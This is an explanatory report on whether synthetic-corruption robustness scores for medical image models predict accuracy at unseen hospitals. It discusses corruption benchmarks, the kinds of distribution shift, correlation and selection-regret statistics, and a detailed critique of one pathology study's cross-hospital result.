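# Do synthetic-corruption scores predict real cross-site failures in medical imaging?

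## Corruption scores, hospital shifts and the step from one to the other

A medical image model is a program trained on labelled examples to interpret scans, photographs or microscope slides. It may distinguish tumour from normal tissue, grade retinal disease or outline an organ. Developers usually first measure its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered images from the same source as the training images. The model may do much worse at a hospital that later adopts it, where the scanners, staining chemicals and patients are different. A cross-site failure is a drop in accuracy between sites that is large enough to matter clinically.

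Labelled images from many hospitals are hard to get, so some researchers test models by using software to damage the images they already have. They add noise or blur, compress the file or shift the colours, and then measure how much worse the model does. Each such change is called a synthetic corruption, and a model's corruption score is its error or accuracy averaged over a set of them. The score takes little computation and is easy for anyone to reproduce, but it is much less clear whether it helps identify models that will fail at a new hospital.

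### How a corruption benchmark works

The usual method comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It starts with ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and applies 15 functions that each corrupt a picture in one way. Some add noise, and others blur the picture, add snow, frost or fog, or degrade it digitally, for instance by compression. Each function has five strength settings, called severities, so every photograph yields 75 corrupted copies, which make up the benchmark ImageNet-C. The copies keep their original labels because the corruptions don't change what is in the photograph. A model under test should not have trained on these corruptions, because it could learn to undo them without becoming more robust in general.

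Scoring is a matter of averaging. Let E(c, s) be the share of images that a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, applied the recipe to digital pathology with nine corruptions, among them pen marks and air bubbles on the slide, and defined two scores:

CE = the mean of E(c, s) over all nine corruptions and five severities

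rCE = CE / clean error

CE stands for corruption error and rCE for relative corruption error. One of the datasets, PatchCamelyon, consists of small squares of lymph node tissue, and the task is to detect whether each square contains metastatic cancer. Three of the ten networks tested on it show how much the results depend on the choice of score.

| Model | Clean error | CE | rCE | CE minus clean error |
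|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 14.94% | 26.87% | 1.80 | 11.93 points |
| VGG16 | 10.34% | 23.16% | 2.24 | 12.82 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.68% | 26.60% | 2.75 | 16.92 points |

Out of 10,000 damaged squares, AlexNet, a network from 2012, would misclassify 2,687 and MobileNetV2, a newer, lightweight one, 2,660. Their rCE scores differ much more, with AlexNet's error growing by a factor of 1.80 and MobileNetV2's by 2.75. The whole difference comes from the denominator, the error on clean images, which is far lower for MobileNetV2. Among all ten networks, MobileNetV2 has the lowest clean error, VGG16 the lowest CE and AlexNet the lowest rCE, so a developer could defend any of the three as the best model.

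CE measures how often a model errs on damaged images, and rCE measures how much worse it does on them than on clean ones. A low rCE is a good sign only if the model was accurate to begin with. A program that tossed a coin would be wrong about half the time on clean and damaged images alike, so its rCE would be 1, better than that of every network Zhang and colleagues tested.

Scores with the same name also differ between papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error under each corruption by AlexNet's, then average the 15 results into a mean corruption error (mCE). They divide because some corruptions, such as fog, hide more of a picture than others, such as a change of brightness. Their relative score subtracts the clean error, whereas Zhang and colleagues divide by it. With subtraction, VGG16 comes close to AlexNet, as the last column of the table shows, while by rCE it is well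 behind.

The average score also depends on how corruptions are weighted. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions that occur with roughly their real-world frequency, but their benchmark gives equal weight to all 15 types and all five severities. This is reasonable when the frequencies are unknown, but a hospital whose only fault is one badly focused slide scanner would need very different weights. Severity levels are also a convention. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark with 40 types of change, sets them by a numerical index of how similar the altered image is to the original, from 0.90–0.98 at level one down to 0.50–0.59 at level five. This makes blur and noise of the same level comparable, but it does not tie any level to the difference between images from two actual scanners.

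MedMNIST-C is probably the best-known medical counterpart to ImageNet-C. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built it from 12 public datasets covering 9 imaging modalities, including chest X-ray, abdominal CT, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. They chose the corruptions for each dataset after researching the artefacts that occur in that kind of image. Pathology slides get stain deposits and bubbles, X-rays get several kinds of noise, and pictures of skin lesions get the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves. Because some diseases are rare in these datasets, they use balanced error, which counts every class equally, and again divide it by AlexNet's. They present the benchmark as a test of robustness to "real-world artifacts and distribution shifts", but all its images are altered copies of the original test images, so none come from a new hospital or device.

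### What changes at a new hospital

A held-out site is a hospital, laboratory or device that supplied no images for training or for choosing between models. In its nonbinding December 2024 guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled devices, the US FDA recommends that test data "should generally be from multiple sites different from those" that produced the training and tuning data. Tuning here means comparing a few trained models and picking one.

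Holding a site out of training can sharply change a result. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, used 460 liver MRI examinations from three scanners. One of their models used measurements of the liver's shape and texture to recognise cirrhosis, the last stage of scarring. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with the disease above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing. When all three scanners contributed training data, the model reached 0.726 on scanner B2. When B2 contributed none, the score fell to 0.171, which means the model mostly ranked patients the wrong way round. The team traced the gap to a fault in their own software, which had left the cropped liver image empty in 115 of the 460 examinations. With B2 in the training data, the model had apparently learned to compensate for the faulty measurements.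 The result is about a held-out scanner, and the test was not fully independent, because the team had already used B2 to check their methods during development.

Scanners are only one of the things that differ between sites. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the differences a precise form. Write Y for the disease, Z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and X for the image. Where a biopsy or laboratory test establishes the disease, the disease shapes the anatomy and the anatomy shapes the image, so the probability of a case splits into three factors:

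P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(X | Z)

The first factor is how common the disease is, the second is how it manifests in the body, and the third is how the equipment turns the body into an image. Any of them can differ between hospitals. When the label is itself a reading of the image, such as a radiologist's hand-drawn outline, the relationship between image and label, P(Y | X), can differ too. Three groups of shifts are enough for this report.

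| Kind of change | What differs between sites | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition shift | The image that a given anatomy produces | Scanner, resolution, imaging protocol |
| Change in patient mix | Who the patients are, how common the disease is, how it shows itself | Age, case selection, share of advanced disease |
| Change in labelling | The label that a given image receives | Grading policy, experience of the annotators |

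A synthetic corruption changes only the third factor, P(X | Z), so the patient, disease and label stay the same while the image changes. This is a strength, because any loss of accuracy must come from the change to the image. It also means that a corruption benchmark includes no changes in patient mix or labelling.

At real sites, these kinds of shift usually occur together. Castro and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model for outlining brain tumours that is trained on scans from a 3-tesla research scanner, mostly of older patients. It is then used on 1.5-tesla clinical scanners with patients of a different age range, so both the images and the brains differ. In the liver data of Pritha and colleagues, cirrhosis made up 38% of the examinations on one scanner, 61% on another and 52% on B2, so recognising the scanner would give a model some information about whether a patient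 had cirrhosis.

### Taking the step: a study of abdominal CT

*Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (Basu, 2026) draws conclusions about hospitals from simulated image changes. Basu tested the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose program that outlines whatever object a user points to, on outlining the spleen in 1,051 CT slices from 41 scans in one public dataset. Basu applied five kinds of change to the slices, each at two settings, for ten alterations in all: blur, noise, loss of resolution, contrast and brightness curve. The paper pairs each alteration with a clinical counterpart, for example added noise with detector noise.

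The measure was the Dice score, which expresses how far two outlines overlap:

Dice = 2 × |X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|)

X is the set of pixels inside the model's outline, Y is the set inside the correct one, and the bars denote the number of pixels in a set. Identical outlines score 1, and outlines with no pixels in common score 0. SAM averaged 0.9145 on clean slices, and its average changed by less than 0.01 under each of the ten conditions. On clean slices, 0.67% had a Dice score below 0.5, and this share did not rise significantly under any of the conditions.

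In eight of the ten conditions the average score rose slightly. Basu attributes this to the smoothing of noisy images, which is plausible for blur but cannot explain why adding noise also raised the score, by 0.0031 at the lower setting and 0.0038 at the higher. The box used to mark the spleen may have more to do with it. SAM received a box drawn around the correct outline, which gave the organ's position and extent, so blur or noise had less chance to do harm. If an organ were a perfect ellipse aligned with its box, simply filling in the box would score 0.88, though the score would be lower for the spleen because its shape is less regular. A box does not guarantee success either, since SAM reached only 0.515 on brain tumours in MRI with boxes of the same kind.

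In the discussion, Basu warns against reading the results as a general claim of fitness for clinical use and calls for validation at several institutions. The conclusion makes a stronger claim about "digital twins", computer models of individual patients that hospitals would update as new scans arrive. Basu writes that twins built on SAM "can expect stable segmentation behavior" across the moderate differences between scanners that are typical of multi-site care. This is an inference, because the study measured only stability under ten software changes and had no held-out hospital or second scanner to compare.

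Cui and colleagues make a similar inference on a larger scale. They also simulated all their changes, and they offer the results as guidelines for deployment. They found that models lost about half as much overlap when developers retrained all of the weights (0.025 on average) as when they trained only a small set of added ones (0.048), so they recommend full retraining. This may be good advice, but they did not check it at a hospital.

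Other papers don't use corruption scores to draw conclusions about performance across hospitals. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) uses the Dice score to compare the outlines that a model draws on a clean brain scan and on an artificially damaged copy, and treats the score "only as prediction stability under corruption and not as segmentation accuracy". *Any-to-All MRI Synthesis* (2026), which studies a model that generates missing types of MRI image, lists image corruption and clinical domain shift as separate parts of its robustness tests, and repeats the corruption tests on two external datasets.

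### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the inference from a good corruption score to a low risk of cross-site failure rests on four premises:

1. The score measures something beyond clean accuracy.
2. Robustness to one change carries over to others.
3. The simulated changes resemble real acquisition shifts.
4. Cross-site failures come mainly from acquisition.

How well each premise must hold depends on how the scores are used. A developer who only wants to choose between two models can use unrealistic corruptions as long as they distort both models' scores equally. A hospital that wants to know how much accuracy it will lose needs the size of the predicted drop to be right.

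The first premise matters because a model that is accurate on clean images tends to be accurate on corrupted ones, and may well be accurate at new hospitals too. A corruption score could then agree with performance at new hospitals and still add nothing to clean accuracy, which developers already know. Supporting the premise would require models with equal clean accuracy but different corruption scores, and evidence that those with better scores also perform better at held-out sites. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains from AlexNet to later networks were "mostly explained by accuracy improvements". Their data include exceptions, such as DenseNet-121, which made more errors on clean photographs than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but had the lower mCE (73.4% against 76.7%). MedMNIST-C shows a sharper contrast. AlexNet and a vision transformer, a newer design, had nearly the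 same balanced accuracy on clean images (78.7% and 78.9%), but on corrupted images AlexNet fell to 62.9% and the transformer only to 72.0%. Corruption scores therefore sometimes separate models that clean accuracy does not, though both comparisons involve only simulated changes. Zhang and colleagues also correlated CE with error on separate test images, which in one dataset came from hospitals outside the training data.

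The second premise is needed because no benchmark can list every change that a hospital might bring. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected progress on ImageNet-C to "indicate general robustness gains" because its corruptions are many and varied. Supporting the premise would require evidence that models which resist the listed changes also resist unlisted ones of a different kind. Results within a single benchmark already give some reason for doubt. Di Salvo and colleagues report ResNet-50's error as a percentage of AlexNet's. It was 177% under digital corruptions such as compression, 110% under noise and 95% under task-specific corruptions, so which network is more robust depends on the type of corruption.

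The third premise has some support from evidence that synthetic corruptions look realistic. Zhang and colleagues showed experts 135 corrupted PatchCamelyon images, and the experts thought 127 of them likely to occur in practice. This supports the realism of individual images, but a new scanner or staining protocol tends to alter all of a site's images in the same way, and a set of individually realistic corruptions may not reproduce that change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions are "not equivalent to real-world ones", though they expect performance on them to reflect how well a model adapts. A proper test would compare real images from two devices with simulated versions of the difference between them, and check whether the same models perform worse under both.

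The fourth premise concerns hospitals more than images. If a model fails at a new site because the patients are sicker, or because the local pathologists grade more strictly, even a perfect corruption score would not have predicted the failure. Supporting the premise means sorting real failures by cause, which is hard to do after the fact. As *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains, a change in image appearance can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is. The clearest evidence would come from scanning the same patients on two machines, or the same slides on two scanners, because the patients and diagnoses then stay fixed and only the acquisition varies.

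## What it means for one score to predict another

Testing these premises means comparing corruption scores with results from held-out sites. Researchers usually run both tests on a set of models, called a model panel, and summarize the results as one correlation. If the correlation is high, they may say that the score "predicts" performance at new sites. How much that helps a hospital depends on what the score predicts and on which models and images were used.

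### Four kinds of prediction

The word can stand for any of four claims:

- **Order:** models with better scores do better at the new site.
- **Level:** a model's accuracy under corruption is close to its accuracy at the site.
- **Drop:** the loss of accuracy under corruption matches the loss at the site.
- **Threshold:** the score shows whether a given model falls below an acceptable minimum at a given site.

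The figures in this table are invented. Both hospitals are held-out sites, and accuracy below 78% counts as failure.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under corruption | Hospital P | Hospital Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 84% | 74% | 81% |
| B | 92% | 82% | 71% | 83% |
| C | 90% | 81% | 70% | 80% |
| D | 86% | 79% | 68% | 82% |

At hospital P, ranking the four models by corruption score gives the correct order, but each model's accuracy is 10 or 11 points below its score. The average drop from clean accuracy is about 20 points, compared with 9 under corruption. All four models fail at P, although all four would have passed based on their scores. At hospital Q, each score is within 3 points of the model's accuracy there, the average drop is 9 points, the same as under corruption, and all four models pass, as their scores predicted. But the scores don't help in choosing between the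 models, since D has the lowest score and does better than A, which has the highest.

The error at hospital P is easier to fix than the one at hospital Q. A developer who knew from earlier hospitals that real accuracy tends to be about 11 points below the score could subtract 11. Subtracting the same number from every model's score would not correct the ranking at hospital Q, because the models would stay in the same order.

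If a model's clean accuracy is known, predicting its accuracy on new data also predicts its drop, but the two measures can rank models differently. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on new data and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new data but loses almost three times as much accuracy. A developer would probably deploy the second, while a researcher studying robustness might prefer the first.

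### Correlation and selection regret

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If model i scores xᵢ on the corruption test and yᵢ at the new site, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the panel, then:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Spearman's correlation, the usual rank correlation, applies the same formula to the models' ranks. When there are no ties it simplifies to:

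r_s = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Both measures run from -1 to 1. In the invented table, Spearman's correlation is 1 at hospital P and Pearson's is 0.99. At hospital Q the ranks differ by 2, 1, 1 and 2, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0, and Pearson's is -0.12. Neither measure reflects the 11-point error at P, because subtracting the same amount from every model's score leaves a correlation unchanged. A correlation is therefore evidence about the models' order, and in Pearson's case their relative spacing, but not about whether any model is good enough to use.

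Some papers instead use Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of tests of language models and found that Pearson's correlation was typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall's for the same pair of tests. A threshold for good agreement, such as 0.8, is therefore hard to interpret unless the coefficient is named.

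A developer who wants to deploy one model cares most about the top of the ranking. Selection regret is the accuracy lost by deploying the model that the score ranks first:

regret = (accuracy at the site of the best model there) − (accuracy at the site of the model with the best score)

At hospital P the regret is zero because A, though it fails, is the best model available. At hospital Q the regret is only 2 points, even though the correlation is zero. Regret can also be large when the correlation is high. Suppose a score ranks ten models correctly, except that it puts the fifth-best model first and moves the four better ones down a place each. Spearman's correlation is still 0.88, but the developer deploys the fifth-best model, and the regret depends on how much worse it is than the best. For this kind of reason, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), a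 study of how to choose language models for further training, reports both each benchmark's correlation and how well it covers the top of the ranking.

Regret can be very large at a real held-out hospital. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node images from several hospitals, with one hospital held out for testing. Among models with 95% clean accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. A developer who picked among them by clean accuracy could have lost up to 45 points. A corruption score that helped the developer avoid the worst of these models would be valuable, even if it ranked the rest badly.

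### Clean accuracy as a common cause

Two scores can rise and fall together because a third quantity drives both. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with spelling ability because older children have bigger feet and spell better. Clean accuracy may similarly drive both synthetic-corruption scores and cross-site performance, which is the worry behind the first premise.

Such a common factor can be strong. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* cover 17 tests of AI systems, and the median rank correlation is 0.73 between all tests and still 0.68 between tests from different categories. With images, after rescaling the accuracies, Miller and colleagues found that clean accuracy explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on small photographs with artificial fog, and more than 99% on a newly collected set of similar photographs. Accuracy in fog must then predict accuracy on the new photographs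 extremely well, but a developer could have predicted both from clean accuracy alone.

Partial correlation estimates what is left of the relation between two scores after removing the part that a third explains. Let X be the corruption score, Y performance at the new site and Z clean accuracy:

r_XY·Z = (r_XY − r_XZ × r_YZ) / √[(1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²)]

Suppose clean accuracy correlates 0.8 with both corruption score and site performance. If the raw correlation between corruption score and site performance is 0.64, the partial correlation is (0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8)/0.36 = 0, and the corruption test adds nothing to clean accuracy as a predictor. If the raw correlation is 0.75, the partial correlation is 0.11/0.36, or about 0.31, and the test is modestly informative. Since a rise of 0.11 in the raw correlation can make this difference, papers need to report all three correlations.

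A more intuitive way to do the same calculation is to fit a line that predicts each score from clean accuracy, take each model's distance above or below its line, and correlate the two sets of distances. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) did this with curves instead of straight lines, for language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested each model repeatedly during training on seven datasets other than the one it was learning from. After they removed the influence of accuracy on the original data, some pairs of datasets had a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The result does not carry over directly to hospitals, because these were language tasks and the repeated tests came from successive stages of the same training runs. But it shows that agreement between two shifted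 tests can depend on which model is tested.

Effective robustness removes the same influence and gives a figure for each model. Taori and colleagues define it as:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

For a model f, acc₁ is clean accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted data. The function β gives the shifted-data accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimate β from models trained without special attempts at robustness. They convert each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, and fit a straight line. In their two-model example, β might be 65% for a clean accuracy of 80%, and 80% for a clean accuracy of 90%. The first model, which scores 75% on the shifted data, would then have an effective robustness of 75 − 65 = +10 points, and the second, which scores 76%, would have 76 − 80 = −4 points.

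A training method can lower a model's accuracy everywhere and still raise its effective robustness, if accuracy on the shifted data falls by less than β predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data that the method causes. For ordinary photographs, they found only a weak correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness to natural changes. In medicine, a usable β may be hard to find. Miller and colleagues found no precise line relating clean accuracy to accuracy at the unseen Camelyon17 hospital, so the expected accuracy there is very uncertain.

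### Which models are in the panel

The correlation between two tests depends on the panel as well as on the tests. In *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, Bland and Altman (2011) report a correlation of 0.82 between body mass index and waist measurements across a whole sample. When they divided the people into four ranges of body mass index, the correlation was lower in every range because there was less variation to explain. The underlying relation had not changed, and a fitted line would have had the same slope throughout, apart from chance.

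The size of this effect is easy to calculate when the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it. If a panel with correlation r is narrowed so that the spread of its corruption scores is only a fraction u of what it was, the new correlation is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and a quarter of the original spread, r′ is about 0.32. Conversely, adding some very weak and some very strong models to a panel could raise its correlation from 0.32 to 0.8 without making the test any better at separating the models that a hospital might buy. Perlitz and colleagues found that language-model tests also agreed less over models with neighbouring ranks than over models drawn at random. They recommend reporting agreement for several ranges of quality.

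Camelyon17 results show how much the range of accuracies at a single held-out hospital depends on which models are compared. The networks that Miller and colleagues trained from scratch ranged from chance accuracy to 95%. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) tested models pretrained on large general image collections, and all of them exceeded 90% at the held-out hospital. A corruption score would therefore have much more variation to predict among the models trained from scratch. Among the pretrained models, a low correlation might only mean that the models were nearly equal, in which case choosing the wrong one would reduce accuracy only slightly.

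*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn from tables, derives how closely two independent benchmarks should agree on a ranking of models. Their expected disagreement shrinks exponentially as both add datasets. In the long run, the rate depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart, so agreement improves slowly when two models are almost equal.

The number of models also matters, and seeds make it hard to count them. A seed is the number that sets the random choices in training, such as a network's starting values. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, that differed only in their seed. Accuracy on clean everyday photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across the copies. On heavily pixelated versions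 of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The team found no clear correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy across the 50 copies, as one would expect when clean accuracy barely varies. Results from a single copy can therefore misrepresent an architecture, so it is good practice to train several.

Counting those copies as separate models is a mistake when the question is whether the score can compare different designs. An example from medical statistics shows why. In *Correlation, regression, and repeated data*, Bland and Altman (1994) randomly generated five pairs of readings of two unrelated quantities for each of five imaginary patients. Treating the 25 pairs as independent gave a correlation of -0.47 that looked statistically significant (P = 0.02). The patients' averages had a stronger correlation, -0.67, but with five points it was not significant (P = 0.22).

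The same problem affects the pathology study by Zhang and colleagues. On microscope images of cervical cells, they report a correlation of 0.45 between error under corruption and error at hospitals outside the training data. They calculated it from 30 points, apparently ten networks trained with three seeds each. For 30 independent models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.45 would run from 0.11 to 0.70. For ten, it would run from -0.25 to 0.84, which includes zero. There may be even fewer than ten independent models, since four of the networks are versions of ResNet and two are versions of EfficientNet.

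### The test images and the measure of success

Measured performance at a new site is an estimate, and often a rough one. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n independent images is √(p(1 − p)/n). D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease on 287 images from a type of camera absent from its training data. At an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way for 287 images, compared with about 1 point for the 3,712 in their main test set. A hospital that measured 80% accuracy on 287 images could not be confident that the model's true accuracy was above a 78% minimum.

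Noise of this kind also makes real correlations look weaker. Suppose the true scores of a panel of models at the new site have a standard deviation of 2 points, and sampling adds independent noise of the same size to each result. A true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.57, even if the corruption scores were exact. In practice the noise is partly shared, because researchers test all the models on the same images and an unusually hard sample lowers every score. The difference between two models' scores depends only on the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If model A alone is right on 20 images and model B alone on 12, A leads by 2.8 points on a test of 287 images, but if the two models were equally accurate, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

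Many images from a few patients carry less information than the same number of independent images. With m images per slide and a correlation of c between results on the same slide, n images carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)c) independent ones. If c = 0.1, 10,000 tissue patches from 50 slides are equivalent to about 480 independent patches. Miller and colleagues suspect that similar patches account for some of the variation in models' results at the unseen Camelyon17 hospital. In an experiment with ordinary photographs, they filled a test set with altered copies of a few images, and the models' results became much more scattered.

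The last choice is what to measure. AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks cases, but clinics usually act on a fixed threshold, for example by referring every patient with a predicted probability of at least 0.5. Suppose a new scanner reduces every predicted probability to 60% of its former value. AUC stays the same, but the clinic no longer refers patients whose predicted probability would previously have been between 0.5 and about 0.83.

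| | Original scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Five patients with the disease | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.48, 0.42, 0.36, 0.24 |
| Five patients without it | 0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.27, 0.18, 0.12, 0.09, 0.06 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| Average predicted probability | 46% | 28% |

The order of the ten patients is the same on both scanners, so the AUC does not change. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, falls from four in five to one in five. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, also fails, since half the patients have the disease but the average prediction is 28%. A hospital with enough labelled local cases could restore sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but it would first have to notice the drop, and even a corruption score that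 predicted AUC perfectly would not reveal it.

Real models can also diverge in this way. In the eye study, AUC varied more between the ten copies on the unfamiliar camera than on the main test set, and the unfamiliar camera's smaller sample did not easily explain the difference. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the unfamiliar one.

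### A checklist for any claimed correlation

The right-hand column applies each question to the cervical-cell result from Zhang and colleagues.

| Question | Answer for the cervical-cell result |
|---|---|
| Did the test site supply any images for training or model selection? | No. The test images came from more than six other hospitals. |
| Which kind of prediction does the figure support? | Order, loosely. A correlation of 0.45 gives no level, drop or threshold. |
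| Which coefficient is it? | Pearson's, so one extreme model could have a large influence. |
| How well does clean accuracy do on its own? | Clean error had a correlation of -0.02 with error at the new hospitals, so it cannot account for the 0.45. |
| How varied are the models? | Eight of the ten convolutional networks had clean errors between 12.56% and 13.51%, which may be why clean error predicted so little. |
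| How many models are independent? | At most ten, if the 30 points include three seeds of each network. |
| How many independent cases are there? | Fewer than the 32,249 test patches. The full collection has about ten patches per slide. |
| What would a developer lose by trusting the score? | Unknown, because a correlation alone does not give the selection regret. |
| Does the outcome match the clinical decision? | Only partly. Error over six cell categories counts a missed high-grade lesion the same as a milder confusion. |

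## Direct tests against unseen hospitals

The pathology study by Zhang and colleagues, the source of the cervical-cell result above, seems to be the only published study that directly compares a corruption score with error at hospitals that supplied no training images. Its results are encouraging for corruption scores, but they come from one dataset and about ten networks.

### The pathology comparison

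Zhang and colleagues altered validation images, which are labelled images that developers keep out of training and use to compare models. They used nine kinds of alteration: JPEG compression, pixelation, defocus blur, motion blur, pen marks, air bubbles, and changes in brightness, saturation and hue. They applied each at five severities, which gave 45 altered versions of every image. They trained ten convolutional networks, which analyse images with small sliding filters, and three vision transformers. The transformers did not train stably on PatchCamelyon's small lymph node images (96 by 96 pixels), so the results for that dataset cover only the convolutional networks.

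The other dataset, LocalTCT, comes from cervical cancer screening at local hospitals. Three pathologists sorted about 175,000 patches from some 16,900 slides into six categories, from negative to high-grade lesion. Only the test patches come from the unseen hospitals.

For each dataset, the team correlated test error with error on clean validation images and with CE, the average error on the altered ones. The last two columns of the table give 95% confidence intervals, calculated by Fisher's standard method.

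| Dataset | Score | Correlation with test error | Interval for 30 independent models | Interval for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon | Clean error | 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.64 | -0.34 to 0.81 |
| PatchCamelyon | CE | 0.51 | 0.18 to 0.74 | -0.18 to 0.86 |
| LocalTCT | Clean error | -0.02 | -0.38 to 0.34 | -0.64 to 0.62 |
| LocalTCT | CE | 0.45 | 0.11 to 0.70 | -0.25 to 0.84 |

The paper's introduction reports the figures of -0.02 and 0.45 for PatchCamelyon, but its results section reports them for LocalTCT, which fits the rest of the paper. On both datasets, CE followed test error more closely than clean error did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their benchmark "can be used to estimate which model has better generalization ability".

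### Where the test slides came from

For PatchCamelyon, that conclusion does not extend to new hospitals, because the training and test patches come from the same two hospitals. The patches are taken from Camelyon16, a 2016 competition on finding breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. Its organisers collected the slides from two Dutch university hospitals, in Nijmegen and Utrecht, and digitized each hospital's slides on a different scanner (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018, *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*). PatchCamelyon keeps the competition's division into training and test slides (Bas Veeling's documentation, *PatchCamelyon (PCam)*). Nijmegen supplied 169 training slides and 74 test slides, and Utrecht supplied 101 and 55 (Owkin, *Fed-Camelyon16*).

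PatchCamelyon tests models on new slides, since no slide appears in both the training and test sets. But the test slides come from the same hospitals and scanners as the training slides, so the rise from 0.37 to 0.51 reflects ordinary variation between slides. LocalTCT is therefore the study's only test on held-out sites.

LocalTCT is also a fairly easy test for a corruption score. Corruptions cannot imitate differences in grading between hospitals, but the same three pathologists labelled the whole collection, so such differences should cause few of the errors. The test result is also a single error rate pooled over all the new hospitals. If a model did well at five of them and badly at the sixth, the pooled rate would barely show it.

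### How much a correlation of 0.45 is worth

A correlation of 0.45 means that CE accounts for about a fifth of the variance in test error (0.45² = 0.20). It may be easier to think in pairs. If both errors are roughly normally distributed across models, a score with correlation r puts a random pair of models in the right order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This is about 65% for CE on LocalTCT and 49% for clean error, which is no better than chance. A developer with no other evidence would do better to use CE, though about one choice in three would still be wrong.

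The 65% is very uncertain because the 0.45 correlation comes from so few independent networks. A study would need about 37 independent networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.45 at the usual 5% significance level.

Developers already have clean error, so they need to know whether CE predicts test error better. Zhang and colleagues published both scores for each network, averaged over seeds. Across the ten convolutional networks, CE and clean error correlate at 0.46 on LocalTCT and 0.44 on PatchCamelyon. With these figures, we can use Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable (here, test error). On LocalTCT, CE's advantage over clean error is significant if the 30 points are independent (p ≈ 0.01), but not if there are effectively only ten (p ≈ 0.2). On PatchCamelyon, it is not significant in either case.

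Zhang and colleagues did not control for clean error, a possible common cause, in their correlations. Applying the partial correlation formula to the same figures gives about 0.52 on LocalTCT and 0.42 on PatchCamelyon. These values are approximate because they combine correlations over 30 runs with one over ten averages. Still, clean accuracy does not seem to explain the LocalTCT result. If that result is wrong, chance is the more likely reason.

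### The networks on which the two scores disagree

Correlations hide the cases that would be most useful to a developer. Here are four of the thirteen networks on LocalTCT:

| Network | Clean error | CE |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | 12.56% | 26.36% |
| ResNet34 | 12.92% | 28.38% |
| ResNet50 | 12.96% | 31.61% |
| DeiT (a transformer) | 13.85% | 27.81% |

EfficientNet-B7 has both the lowest clean error and the lowest CE of the thirteen models. A developer choosing a single model would therefore have picked it by either score, despite the difference between -0.02 and 0.45.

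Further down the list, ResNet34 and ResNet50 are almost equally accurate on clean patches, but ResNet34 does more than 3 points better under corruption. This is the kind of pair the first premise requires, and if ResNet34 also did better at the new hospitals, that would support the corruption score. The paper's main results table omits test error, so it can't be used to make this comparison.

DeiT would be even more interesting because it does worse than eight of the ten convolutional networks on clean patches but better than nine of them on altered ones. However, the LocalTCT correlation apparently leaves out DeiT and the other transformers, since it has 30 points and all thirteen networks with three seeds each would give 39.

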